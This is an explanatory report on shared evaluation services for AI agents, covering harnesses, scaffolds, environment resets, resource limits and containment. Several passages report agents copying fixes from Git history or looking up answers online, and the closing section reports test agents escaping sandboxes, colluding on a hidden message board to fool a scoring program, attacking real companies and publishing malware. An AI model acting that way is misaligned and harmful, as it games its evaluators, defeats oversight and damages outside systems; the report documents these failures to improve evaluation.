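# Evaluation as a service for AI agents: what a shared platform must provide and what it cannot yet grade

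## What an evaluation service is and how an agent is tested

An evaluation service is a central system that runs AI agents from many developers on a set of tasks, under conditions its operator controls, and reports scores that outsiders can compare. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. The operator, not the developer, chooses the tasks, keeps them hidden until the test, and marks the results.

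### Origins

The term "evaluation as a service" predates AI agents. It comes from a 2013 contest in searching tweets at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series in which research groups try out their search engines on a shared collection of documents. Organisers of such contests normally give every group a copy of the collection, but Twitter's terms of service forbade that. In 2011 and 2012 the organisers instead handed out tweet ID numbers and a program for downloading the tweets, which was slow and limited the collection to 16 million tweets. *Infrastructure Support for Evaluation as a Service* (Lin and Efron, 2014) describes how the organisers then gathered 259 million tweets on machines rented from Amazon's cloud service and gave participants a search interface instead of the data. The name was a play on cloud-computing terms like "software as a service". Lin and Efron also published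 an article under that name in the December 2013 issue of SIGIR Forum, a periodical for search researchers.

Twenty groups took part. They ran their software on their own machines, and only the tweets were kept in one place. Lin and Efron suggested going further for material such as medical records, by having participants submit their systems without ever getting access to the data. MIREX, a music retrieval contest, had worked roughly that way since 2005 because copyright prevented its organisers from distributing the recordings.

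Two years later, a workshop in Switzerland produced a white paper, *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015), that set out the idea in general terms. It contrasts two ways of running a contest. In the usual way, "data-to-algorithms", organisers release the test data without the answers, and participants run their software on their own computers and send in the output. In "algorithms-to-data", the data stay on a central system and the participants' programs run there.

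The white paper gives three reasons for preferring the central system. First, the data may be too large to move, since a realistic test of web search could need petabytes. Second, the organisers may have no right to distribute the data because of privacy (patient records), licence terms (tweets) or commercial secrecy (a company's internal documents). Third, the data may change in real time. A result based on last year's clicks is of little use to a firm that recommends news articles to readers as they click.

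VISCERAL, a European project that tested software for analysing three-dimensional medical scans, is a good example of how an evaluation service works. Each participant received a virtual machine, a simulated computer running in the cloud, with access to a set of training scans, and installed their software on it. For the test, the organisers locked participants out of the machines, connected the machines to separate storage that held the test scans, and ran the software, so participants never saw the test scans.

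Besides preserving secrecy, keeping the software let organisers run it again later on data that did not exist when it was written. PAN, a series of contests on questions such as who wrote a given text, had collected more than 150 programs by the time of the white paper. But participants had to reinstall everything on an unfamiliar machine, which sometimes lacked the graphics processors they needed. Some in VISCERAL felt they had lost control once they could no longer see the data. Others left rented machines running idle at the organisers' expense.

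Confidentiality is also a reason to test agents through a service, but size mostly isn't, because a bug report and the code around it fit on a laptop. *EvalAI* (2019), which describes an open-source evaluation platform, sums up a further reason, specific to agents, as "environments, not datasets". One task planned for the platform would place an agent at a random spot in a simulated building and ask it, for example, what colour the car was. The agent would have to move around to find out, so participants couldn't submit a file of answers prepared at home. They would have to upload the agent itself, packed in a container (a bundle of a program with everything it needs to run), and the platform would run it in test environments that the participants had never seen.

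Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, applied evaluation as a service to language software. They objected to rankings based on self-reported scores, because nobody could check the scores and nobody had tested the older models on newer datasets. Researchers uploaded their models to Dynaboard, which ran them all on the same data and virtual hardware, measured speed and memory use as well as accuracy, and could test old models on new datasets. The models were simple by present standards, though, and for most tasks they took in a text and returned a label.

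In 2015 the white paper used Kaggle, the largest host of data-science contests, as its example of a platform that still shipped data to participants. Kaggle's website described moving data as "an unavoidable part of practicing data science". At least some Kaggle contests now work differently. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, which tests agents on games, entrants submit code. Kaggle runs it once to check that it works and again on a hidden set of games to produce the score. Kaggle also offers short "standardized agent exams", which Kang and Aaron (2026) describe in *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*. The owner pastes a one-line prompt into an agent, the agent takes the exam, and a score appears on a public table. More than 500 agents took the exams in the first week. Kaggle sets the tasks but the owner runs the agent, so Kaggle controls much less of what happens during the test. Research projects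 such as AgentBeats and the leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) present in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* aim to provide shared infrastructure for agents of many designs.

AWS and Google sell similar services, but in both the customer decides what the agent should be able to do. AWS offers 13 ready-made graders and lets customers add their own reference answers (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available*, 2026). Google offers more than 20 ready-made metrics, generates test cases, simulates users, and keeps the datasets in the customer's own project. These services help a company improve its own agent, but outsiders can't use the results to compare agents because each customer chooses its own tests.

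### Benchmarks, leaderboards, libraries and monitoring

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A leaderboard is a table of results, which may include whatever scores developers chose to submit. An evaluation service runs the tasks itself, and how it runs them can change the score. Kaggle once published a benchmark with an AI lab, and a competing lab objected to its own model's result, reran the benchmark and published a much better one. In Kang's account, the competing lab had switched on compaction, a feature that condenses an agent's earlier work so that a long task still fits in the model's working memory, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. Both results were correctly labeled with the same benchmark's name, even though they came from different experiments.

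An open-source test library is evaluation software that users run themselves. *READY or Not* (2026) describes two widely used libraries. Inspect AI standardises how people specify tasks, connect agents, score them and log the results. Harbor packages each task in a container with a script that checks the answer. A developer can install either one, pick the tasks, and repeat the run until the score looks good. A service may well use such a library underneath, but someone other than the developer picks the tasks and runs the evaluation, in the same way for everyone.

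Production monitoring grades an agent on the work it does for real users. AWS sells both "on-demand" evaluation, which runs tests that the developer starts, and "online" evaluation, which samples live traffic and scores it. Monitoring catches requests that nobody thought to write a test for, which is Google's main argument for it. But live requests seldom come with a known right answer. Two companies' agents also serve different customers, so a difference in their scores could be due to the customers rather than the agents.

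These tools serve different people. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish between builders, who want to know whether a recent change broke anything, users, who want a ranking to choose from, and scientists, who want to know where the field stands. They consider the scientists' question the shakiest because there is no agreed definition of abilities such as "reasoning", even in humans. A shared service is best suited to the users' question. Builders can learn from it too, but they will usually get answers faster from a library on a local machine.

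### One trial, from task to score

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes one example, a competition for small coding agents. Each task is a bug report from a public Python project. Teams submit a directory of configuration files that set the agent's prompts, tools and limits. The organisers supply the same language model to every team.

That division separates the two parts of an agent, the model and its *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In most other settings the developer supplies both. A score therefore measures the two together, and a better scaffold can raise it with no change to the model.

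The *harness* is the platform's own software, which hands out tasks, runs agents and collects results. The word causes a lot of confusion because it can also refer to the scaffold. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness" (the platform's software) from an "agent harness" (the scaffold). *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test built from tasks that experts submitted, uses "harness" for the scaffold. It is easiest to use the word only for the platform's software.

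A *trial* is one attempt by one agent at one task. To start it, the harness loads the task (the instructions and the criteria for success) and sets up an *environment* (the files, programs, websites or simulated people that the agent will act on). In the coding competition, the environment is a sandbox, a walled-off computer holding the project's code as it stood at one point in its history. The agent receives the bug report and reads files. It may run the code to reproduce the fault. It then edits the code, tries again, and submits a patch, which is a list of changes. The competition applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. If they pass, the agent has solved the task.

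Other systems follow much the same order, though the details differ. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the agent works on a remote machine with industrial software installed. It reads from an "input" folder and writes to an "output" folder, and the scoring step compares the result with the contents of a "reference" folder. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on work drawn from companies, splits its run into six stages: load the task, set up the environment, start the agent, collect the output, send it to the right grader, and combine the results. *SimLab* (Bernard, Balog and colleagues, 2025) tests conversational agents against simulated users, then deletes the environment so that the next experiment starts clean.

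During the trial, the harness records a full *transcript* of messages, tool calls, results and the final state. An agent's account of its work can be wrong, so the final state needs its own check. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A *grader* turns a finished trial into a score. It can be a program, a language model or a person. An *oracle* is a procedure that people can rely on to determine whether a result is correct. Every service has graders, but they can be wrong, so they are not necessarily oracles. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, on a test about booking a flight, found a loophole in the written policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the trial as a failure.

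### Two example tasks

How close a grader can come to an oracle depends on the work. Two tasks sit near opposite ends.

Task A is to fix a reported bug in a software library that has tests. Suppose a function that reads dates crashes on 29 February. A test for this bug is a few lines of code that call the function with that date and check the result. The test fails before the repair and should pass after it. The library also has older tests, perhaps hundreds, that passed before the repair and should still pass. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of such tasks, accepts a solution only if it meets both conditions.

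A program can attempt this grading because it can run the patched code and check how it behaves. Nobody has to compare the agent's patch with the *reference solution*, the repair that a human programmer made. The two may share hardly a line and both work. The library's maintainers have already written executable tests for much of what "working" means. The grade can still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If a test tried only 29 February 2024, a patch that handled that date and no other leap day would pass.

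Task B is to write a market-entry report for a client. Say a manufacturer of household water filters wants to know whether to start selling in Poland, through which shops and at what price. The agent researches the question and delivers a twenty-page report with a recommendation.

A program can check that the file containing those twenty pages opens, that it has a section on competitors, and that the columns in the cost table add up. It can also check facts that have a single right answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, against published figures. A report could pass all these checks and still give the client bad advice.

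A program can grade an agent's report by measuring how closely it resembles one written by an expert, but resemblance is an unreliable measure of quality. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts shared words and phrases. El Filali and Bedar point out that a high ROUGE score guarantees overlap in wording but not accuracy. This flaw is serious for Task B, since a report that ends "enter the market" could share nearly every word with one that ends "do not enter the market". The opposite error is just as likely, because a sound report might reach the client's goal in a way the expert never considered and score badly for being different. In 2019, *EvalAI* described the same difficulty for captions and dialogue, where the set of acceptable answers is huge and the reference answers cover very little of it.

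The underlying problem is that there is no agreed standard a program could apply. Anthropic notes that words like "comprehensive" and "well-sourced" mean one thing for a market scan and another for the checks before a company takeover, that experts may disagree about whether research is complete, and that the facts shift as the sources change. The maintainers settled most of these questions for Task A when they wrote the tests, but much of Task B depends on the client, including how much money it can afford to lose, what it already knows, and which risks worry its owners most.

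Waiting for the outcome doesn't supply an oracle either. The client may ignore the advice. If it follows the advice, the result arrives years later and also depends on exchange rates, a rival's price cut and the quality of the sales manager it hired. Nobody can try the other recommendation in the Polish market under the same conditions and compare the results.

The remaining option is judgment, by people or by language models standing in for them. EvalAI's team paid crowd workers to talk with each agent about pictures for ten rounds and rate the conversation. Most people can tell whether an answer about a picture makes sense, but far fewer can tell whether a distribution plan for water filters does, and those few may disagree. Kang and Aaron had this problem with contest entries at Kaggle, where judging creativity still requires human experts and getting them to agree takes additional work.

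## How any agent can be connected to the platform

Developers build agents in different programming languages and run them in different places. One agent may be a program that prints an answer and stops, while another may be a web service on a company's own machines. But a benchmark usually comes with a script that suits only some of these designs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists this among the causes of irreproducible results. Developers sometimes had to write their own version of the script, which made it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or from a difference in the test.

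The work also grows with the number of agents and benchmarks. AgentBeats gives the example of a commercial agent that may need ten adaptations to run on ten benchmarks. Twenty such agents would need 200. If every agent and benchmark supported the same interface, the total would fall to 30, one for each agent and one for each benchmark.

People often skip this work. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. Of the nine benchmarks they were studying, they found only two on which anyone had already tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

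### One Python function

To connect an agent to Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a developer provides one Python function called `run`. The harness passes the task to this function, which runs the agent however the developer designed it and returns the agent's responses in a dictionary (a set of labelled values). The benchmark's own code then scores the responses. The agent can run on a local computer, in a container or on a rented virtual machine. HAL keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's, because many benchmarks depend on old versions of programs that would clash with the agent's.

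Connecting real agents to HAL took more work than writing one function. Many had a particular company's models written into their code, and companies use different names for the same setting. HAL's team added a translation layer called LiteLLM, then had to fix bugs in it. When OpenAI removed one setting from its o3 and o4-mini models, several agents stopped working. Others failed without an error message, which would have looked like a lack of ability, so the team modified them. An agent on HAL may therefore differ from the version its developer released.

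*SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor web pages over long periods, uses an even simpler connection that needs only a shell command, a line typed into a terminal. The developer leaves blanks in the command for the task and the starting web page. The harness fills them in, runs the command and waits for the program to exit. This works for an agent in any language with any kind of browser, but the harness and the metrics have to handle more.

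Both designs suit an agent that the harness can start as a program. They suit a company less well if its agent depends on private systems or if the company won't share the agent's code.

### Two web addresses

*A Protocol-Driven Platform for Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of LLM Agents* presents the Remote Agent Integration Protocol (RAIP), which lets the platform evaluate an agent where it already runs. The developer sets up two endpoints, which are web addresses that accept requests from other programs. The platform first contacts `/info` to learn the agent's input and output formats. It then sends each task to `/invoke` and receives the agent's output.

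Agents still differ in their formats, so RAIP includes a layer called TaskConfig. If one agent expects a field named "question" and another expects "query", the operator writes a short template for each, and TaskConfig puts the same task into either form. It extracts the answer from the reply with JMESPath, a language for picking values out of structured data. The test questions and the scoring code stay the same.

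RAIP's developers tried it on a course-advice task with 30 examples, which covered searching for courses, giving details and making recommendations. They compared an agent whose model chose which functions to call with one that followed a graph of steps, and swapped between them without changing the data or the scoring. The test was small, and we can infer little from it about agents that spend hours editing files that the platform supplies.

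Leaving the agent on the developer's server also has drawbacks. The developer receives every test question, and the operator has to trust that the same agent answers all of them.

### A benchmark that is itself an agent

AgentBeats builds on two existing protocols, which are published rules for how programs exchange messages. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Through an MCP server, an agent can call tools such as a database search, read documents, and reuse prompts.

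The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a study of the protocol's security, Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it that June to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which applies A2A to nuclear regulation, explains its four building blocks. An *agent card* describes what an agent can do, so that others can find it. Agents send each other *messages*. A *task* is a piece of work with a status, such as submitted, working, completed or waiting for input. An *artifact* is the output, such as a file.

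In AgentBeats, the benchmark is also an agent. A judge agent (a "green agent" in the project's tutorials) holds the tasks and the scoring rules and tests one or more subject agents ("purple agents"). According to AgentBeats, an assessment starts when the judge agent receives a message with the subject agents' web addresses and any settings. It then opens an A2A task and sends out the instructions. The subject agents do the work and send back messages or artifacts, which the judge agent scores before publishing the results as another artifact. Several subject agents can join one assessment, so the same arrangement works for debates and negotiations.

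*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) shows how the two protocols work together. PETSc is a software library for scientific computing. The judge agent sends a programming problem over A2A, and the subject agent returns source files. The judge agent then uses two tools on an MCP server, one to compile the code and one to run it. It needs no information about how the subject agent wrote the code, so the subject agent can run behind a company's firewall.

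A judge agent doesn't have to use a language model to grade. In *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026) built one that sets time limits, reads the answer by fixed rules and compares it with the known answer. It records timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately. They point out that an ordinary benchmark could do all of this too. They see the main gain as letting a developer connect an agent to A2A once, instead of once for every benchmark.

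That saving covers the connection, but not everything an agent needs to do well. The PETSc judge agent takes source files, while Ni and colleagues' judge agent takes one of three labels. Two agents can both support A2A and still fail to exchange anything useful. A developer may still have to adjust an agent's prompts for each judge agent, even if the networking code stays the same.

To put an agent on an AgentBeats leaderboard, a developer packages it in a container and publishes it through GitHub, a site for hosting code. According to AgentBeats, a short file lists the judge agent, the subject agents and the settings. GitHub's machines run the assessment, and the judge agent's author decides whether to add the result to the leaderboard. Developers supply their own access keys for language models, so they pay for what their agents use.

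Some developers can't publish their agents. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five modes of operation designed to keep assessment standardised under real-world limits on openness, privacy and reproducibility. These aims conflict. For instance, an agent that stays on a company's server remains private, but outsiders can't rerun the same version a year later.

Liu and colleagues tested the approach in two studies. The first was a five-month open competition that drew 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents. According to the organisers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), participants first built judge agents, then built subject agents to take on a selection of the best ones, so the 467 subject agents did not all face 298 tests. The numbers are good evidence that many people can build to the interface and that it accommodates many kinds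 of benchmark, but not that the scores were right. Most rounds focused on particular fields, such as finance or healthcare, but Berkeley RDI reported that the last was for general-purpose agents that could do well across many judge agents.

The second study bears more directly on accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran coding agents through AgentBeats and found that the results were consistent with publicly reported ones. They also produced head-to-head comparisons that had been missing. The agreement is reassuring because a faulty connection could easily lower an agent's score. Coding is a favourable case, though, because an agent can submit its patch as a file and tests can grade it.

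### Model, scaffold or product

Once any agent can connect, the entries on a leaderboard may differ in every respect, and it becomes less obvious what a score measures. Most precisely, it measures a *configuration*, meaning one version of a model in one version of a scaffold, with particular settings and tools. A product is the configuration that customers use, including extras such as a memory of earlier conversations.

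Claims about models or scaffolds come from comparing configurations. Write S(m, s) for the score of model m in scaffold s on some benchmark. Then:

- S(m₁, s) − S(m₂, s) compares two models in the same scaffold.
- S(m, s₁) − S(m, s₂) compares two scaffolds with the same model.
- S(m₁, s₁) − S(m₂, s₂) compares two whole configurations, and nobody can tell from this number alone how much of the difference is due to the model.

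HAL's best-known scaffold result is a comparison of whole configurations, each combining a model and a scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171. Running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and the two differed in accuracy by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of scaffolds, but the models differ as well, so the scaffold may account for only part of the gap. The result is still useful to somebody choosing between the two agents, who would pay the full cost whatever caused the difference.

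Cleaner comparisons show that scaffolds do matter. Ni and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 203 logic problems in two scaffolds. For each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises. In the first scaffold, it reasoned step by step in words and got 73.89% right. In the second, it translated the problem into a program for a logic solver, with up to three attempts to get the program working, and got 86.70% right. Most of the gain came from false conclusions, where correct answers rose from 27 to 47 out of 61.

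Costs can also vary widely for the same model. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists Kimi K2.5 at $0.33 in Kimi CLI and $1.07 in Claude Code, both on the "high" reasoning setting. The two entries rank 27th and 31st. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, found that GPT-5.4 models performed better on a set of programming tasks in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in one that offered only a terminal.

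The best scaffold may also depend on the model. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. There may therefore be no single best model for using websites, and a service that requires the same scaffold for every model could affect which one scores highest through its choice of scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues also built a "generalist" scaffold, with the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with scaffolds specialised for particular ones. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. CORE-Agent, the specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench, has prompts that direct it to reproduce research results. A company that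 buys one agent for many kinds of work should probably expect results closer to the generalist's. A service meant to inform such buyers should therefore run the same configuration on all its benchmarks, instead of letting developers submit a different one for each.

Much current work compares whole configurations. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested nine models on extracting information from clinical trial documents. Most ran in scaffolds from their own makers, such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. A difference between those two could come from the model or the scaffold. But four of the nine were Anthropic models that all ran in Claude Code, so comparing those four does provide some evidence about the models. *AgentEval* (2026) likewise treats different scaffolds as different agent configurations, even within a single evaluation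 system.

For most purposes, a shared service should score products, because users choose between products. Researchers who want to learn about models need a second set of runs in which every model uses the same scaffold, preferably repeated with other scaffolds.

### Whether the tested agent is the deployed one

AgentBeats argues that traditional benchmarks force developers to customise their agents, so the tested agent differs from the one that customers use. It claims that assessment over A2A instead "directly reflects production-level performance". This is plausible for an agent that customers already reach through A2A, because the developer can give the judge agent the same address without changing the agent to fit a benchmark.

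However, many products don't work that way. People may use them through a chat window or a code editor. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, has a category for agents that have a user interface but no way for other programs to connect. To test one over A2A, someone would have to build a new connection, and the result would depend partly on how well they built it.

Rules that make a test fair can also change the product being tested. AgentBeats requires agents to start each assessment with no memory of earlier ones, which is reasonable because leftover files could reveal answers. But if a market research agent is valuable mainly because it remembers what a client has rejected, the service would be testing it without its main advantage.

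An interface may also favour some agent designs over others. HAL's function takes in the task at the start and returns the responses at the end, so an agent that would first ask the water-filter manufacturer how much money it can afford to lose cannot do so unless the benchmark includes a simulated client. A2A handles this better because a task can pause while the agent waits for input. But AgentBeats advises developers to keep exchanges infrequent because messages travel slowly over the internet, and that advice suits agents that work alone and deliver a finished product.

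Small mismatches between a benchmark's instructions and a scaffold's can also lower scores. One benchmark in HAL required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold required them to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation for abstaining, which the benchmark counted as a wrong answer.

The more serious objection is that an interface at the agent's boundary hides what happens inside the agent. If an agent returns the twenty-page report on Poland over A2A, the judge agent can read the report but can't see whether the subject agent opened the sources cited in it. HAL runs the agent's code and logs its calls to language models. Kapoor and colleagues used these logs to catch agents looking up a benchmark's answers online.

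There are partial remedies. AgentBeats encourages subject agents to post progress updates but doesn't require it, and the updates may be incomplete. A judge agent can also provide the tools or website and record how the subject agent uses them, but it will miss anything the subject agent does with its own tools. A2A has supported extensions since May 2026, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists "Traceability" among the official examples. An operator could require a similar extension for entry, but might lose companies that regard their agents' inner workings as trade secrets.

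The protocol also does not prove which agent is answering. *A2ABreak* points out that developers write their own agent cards and that signing them is optional. A company could connect a version of its agent tuned for the test. Submitting a container makes this harder because the operator can keep a copy and rerun it, but the container usually calls a language model hosted elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an address without notice.

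A common interface removes one important reason for the tested agent to differ from the deployed one, but several others remain. Operators can at least publish what they know about each agent. *AstaBench* labels every agent by how open it is, from agents whose code and model anyone can download to those available only through a website or app. A separate label shows whether the agent used only the test's standard tools. A service could also publish the versions and dates of the model and scaffold, whether the operator or the developer ran the agent, and whether customers can get the same configuration.

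## Environments that reset, stay the same and contain the agent

An agent's score also depends on the environment it runs in. El Filali and Bedar count the environment's starting state, including its files, caches and stand-in services, as part of the test's input. Two agents that start from different states therefore take different tests, even if they receive the same instructions.

### The life of an environment

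The harness takes each environment through five steps: build, seed, run, inspect and destroy. For the leap-day bug in Task A, it builds a container with the right version of Python and every package the library needs. It seeds the container with a known state, in this case the library's code before the repair. The agent then runs inside the container, reading and changing files. When the agent stops, the harness inspects the final state by running the tests on the changed code. It then destroys the container and creates a new one from the same template for the next trial.

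The restorable snapshot used for seeding may need to include databases, browser cookies, package versions, pending jobs and clocks as well as files, according to *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on evaluation infrastructure. The clock could easily matter in Task A if, for example, one of the library's older tests adds one to the year in today's date. That test would fail on 29 February because the following year has no such date. An agent tested that day would fail even if its work was correct, unless the harness set the clock to the same date for every trial.

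The harness inspects different things in different environments. According to Anthropic, WebArena, which tests agents on using websites, checks the site's database for an order, while OSWorld, in which agents operate a whole desktop computer, examines files, application settings and databases. Comparing the state before and after a trial can also reveal side effects, such as a duplicate invitation from a calendar agent that scheduled the right meeting.

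Some tasks last for hours, and restarting them after every fault would mean repeating a lot of work. The essay therefore recommends checkpoints, which are saved states from which the harness can resume an interrupted trial. An operator can also start two trials from the same checkpoint that differ in only one respect, such as the model, and compare how they continue.

Suppose the harness reuses one container for five trials of Task A. The first agent repairs the function and saves the change in Git, which records the project's history. The harness restores the old files but doesn't clear the Git history, so the second agent finds the repair there and copies it. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage this way in some internal tests.

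Leaks can lower scores too. If the first agent leaves behind a program that takes up most of the memory, the next four trials may crash. Those four failures would share one cause, so anyone who treated them as independent would be too confident in the score.

Sometimes an agent can find the answer in the project's history or online. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max came from retrieving the fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may have come from losing access to online documentation that a human programmer would consult.

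### Containers, virtual machines, simulations and the live web

The steps are much the same for every kind of environment, but some kinds are far easier to reset than others.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Good for code and command-line work | High if package versions stay fixed | Low; starts quickly, and many fit on one machine |
| Virtual machine | Good for desktop software | High from a saved disk, though timing varies | Higher; needs more memory and starts more slowly |
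| Simulated service | Depends on how much its builders copied | High for ordinary software, lower if a language model plays the part | High to build, usually low to run |
| Live web | Complete | Low, because nobody can reset it | Low to set up, high to maintain and supervise |

Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, while each virtual machine has its own. Sharing makes containers lighter, but a flaw in the shared core could let an agent escape. Containers are the usual choice for coding tests, while Epoch AI, a research group, gives virtual machines as the example for tests of computer use. *AlphaEval* uses containers for all 94 of its tasks, which include office work such as human resources.

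A simulated service can be a copy of a shop's website or an imitation airline with a database of bookings. Restoring the database resets the service. Alternatively, a language model can invent the service's replies as the agent works, which saves writing the software but makes the replies vary between trials.

An operator cannot undo changes that other people make to the live web. In Task B, if one agent researches the Polish market for water filters in March and another in June, a rival may have cut its prices in between. The operator could give both agents the same saved collection of web pages, so that they would have the same evidence and a grader could check their facts against it. But the collection would go out of date, and it might not include a page that a good search would have found on the live web.

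Even containers take work to maintain. Epoch AI reports that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. The 23 missing tasks make up 4.6% of the test, so an agent that solved 70% of the 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. That range is wider than many gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard.

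### How memory and time limits change scores

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work in a command-line terminal, did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to differences in how the company's system and the leaderboard's enforced memory limits.

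A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, above which the system kills it. Anthropic had set the two to the same value, so even a momentary spike could end a trial. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts ("1x") to no cap, and kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

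Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% with no cap. Between 1x and 3x, the success rate changed no more than would be expected from chance (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than at 1x (p < 0.01).

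Above 3x, then, the extra resources did more than prevent crashes. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which works under either limit. Raising the limit therefore helps agents that use heavy tools and reduces the advantage of those that use fewer resources.

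The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. The effect was in the same direction across several Claude models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Time limits probably affect scores too, though Anthropic did not measure this. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A one-hour limit would probably cut off many of Sol's trials and fewer of Astra's, which would widen the gap between their scores without any change in either model.

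Slow calls to the model also use up an agent's time limit. An agent that makes 40 calls at 30 seconds each needs 20 minutes. If heavy traffic slows each call to 50 seconds, the same work takes 33 minutes and misses a half-hour limit. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, but has not measured by how much. A company testing its own model can reserve hardware to avoid this, but an outside service can't easily do that, so Anthropic recommends spreading runs across different times of day and several days.

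Anthropic advises publishing both the guaranteed memory and the hard limit. It recommends a gap between them wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance. On Terminal-Bench, it considers a limit of 3x reasonable. The choice between 1x and 3x may still matter, because scores in that range varied by just under 2 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the settings are known to match.

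A shared service can at least give every agent the same settings, which removes accidental differences between competitors. It still has to decide whether to reward agents for using fewer resources, and it could run a sample of tasks at two settings to see whether the ranking changes. Identical settings won't remove ordinary variation in the agents' behaviour. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

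### Keeping the agent inside

Resetting an environment protects the next trial, but not people outside it. If an agent sends an email or publishes a file on the internet, destroying its container won't undo either action. Containment is therefore a separate requirement, and in 2026 it failed at several organisations.

In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring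 program worked so that they could fool it.

Two faults in the test contributed. The agents had separate sandboxes but shared a service for installing software, which gave them a way to find each other. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly received impossible tasks. METR's numbers are approximate because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

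Anthropic's incidents began with a simpler fault, a misconfiguration that gave its models internet access during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three cases, found among 141,006 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems, then stopped after identifying them as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so an operator can't rely on victims to report an incident.

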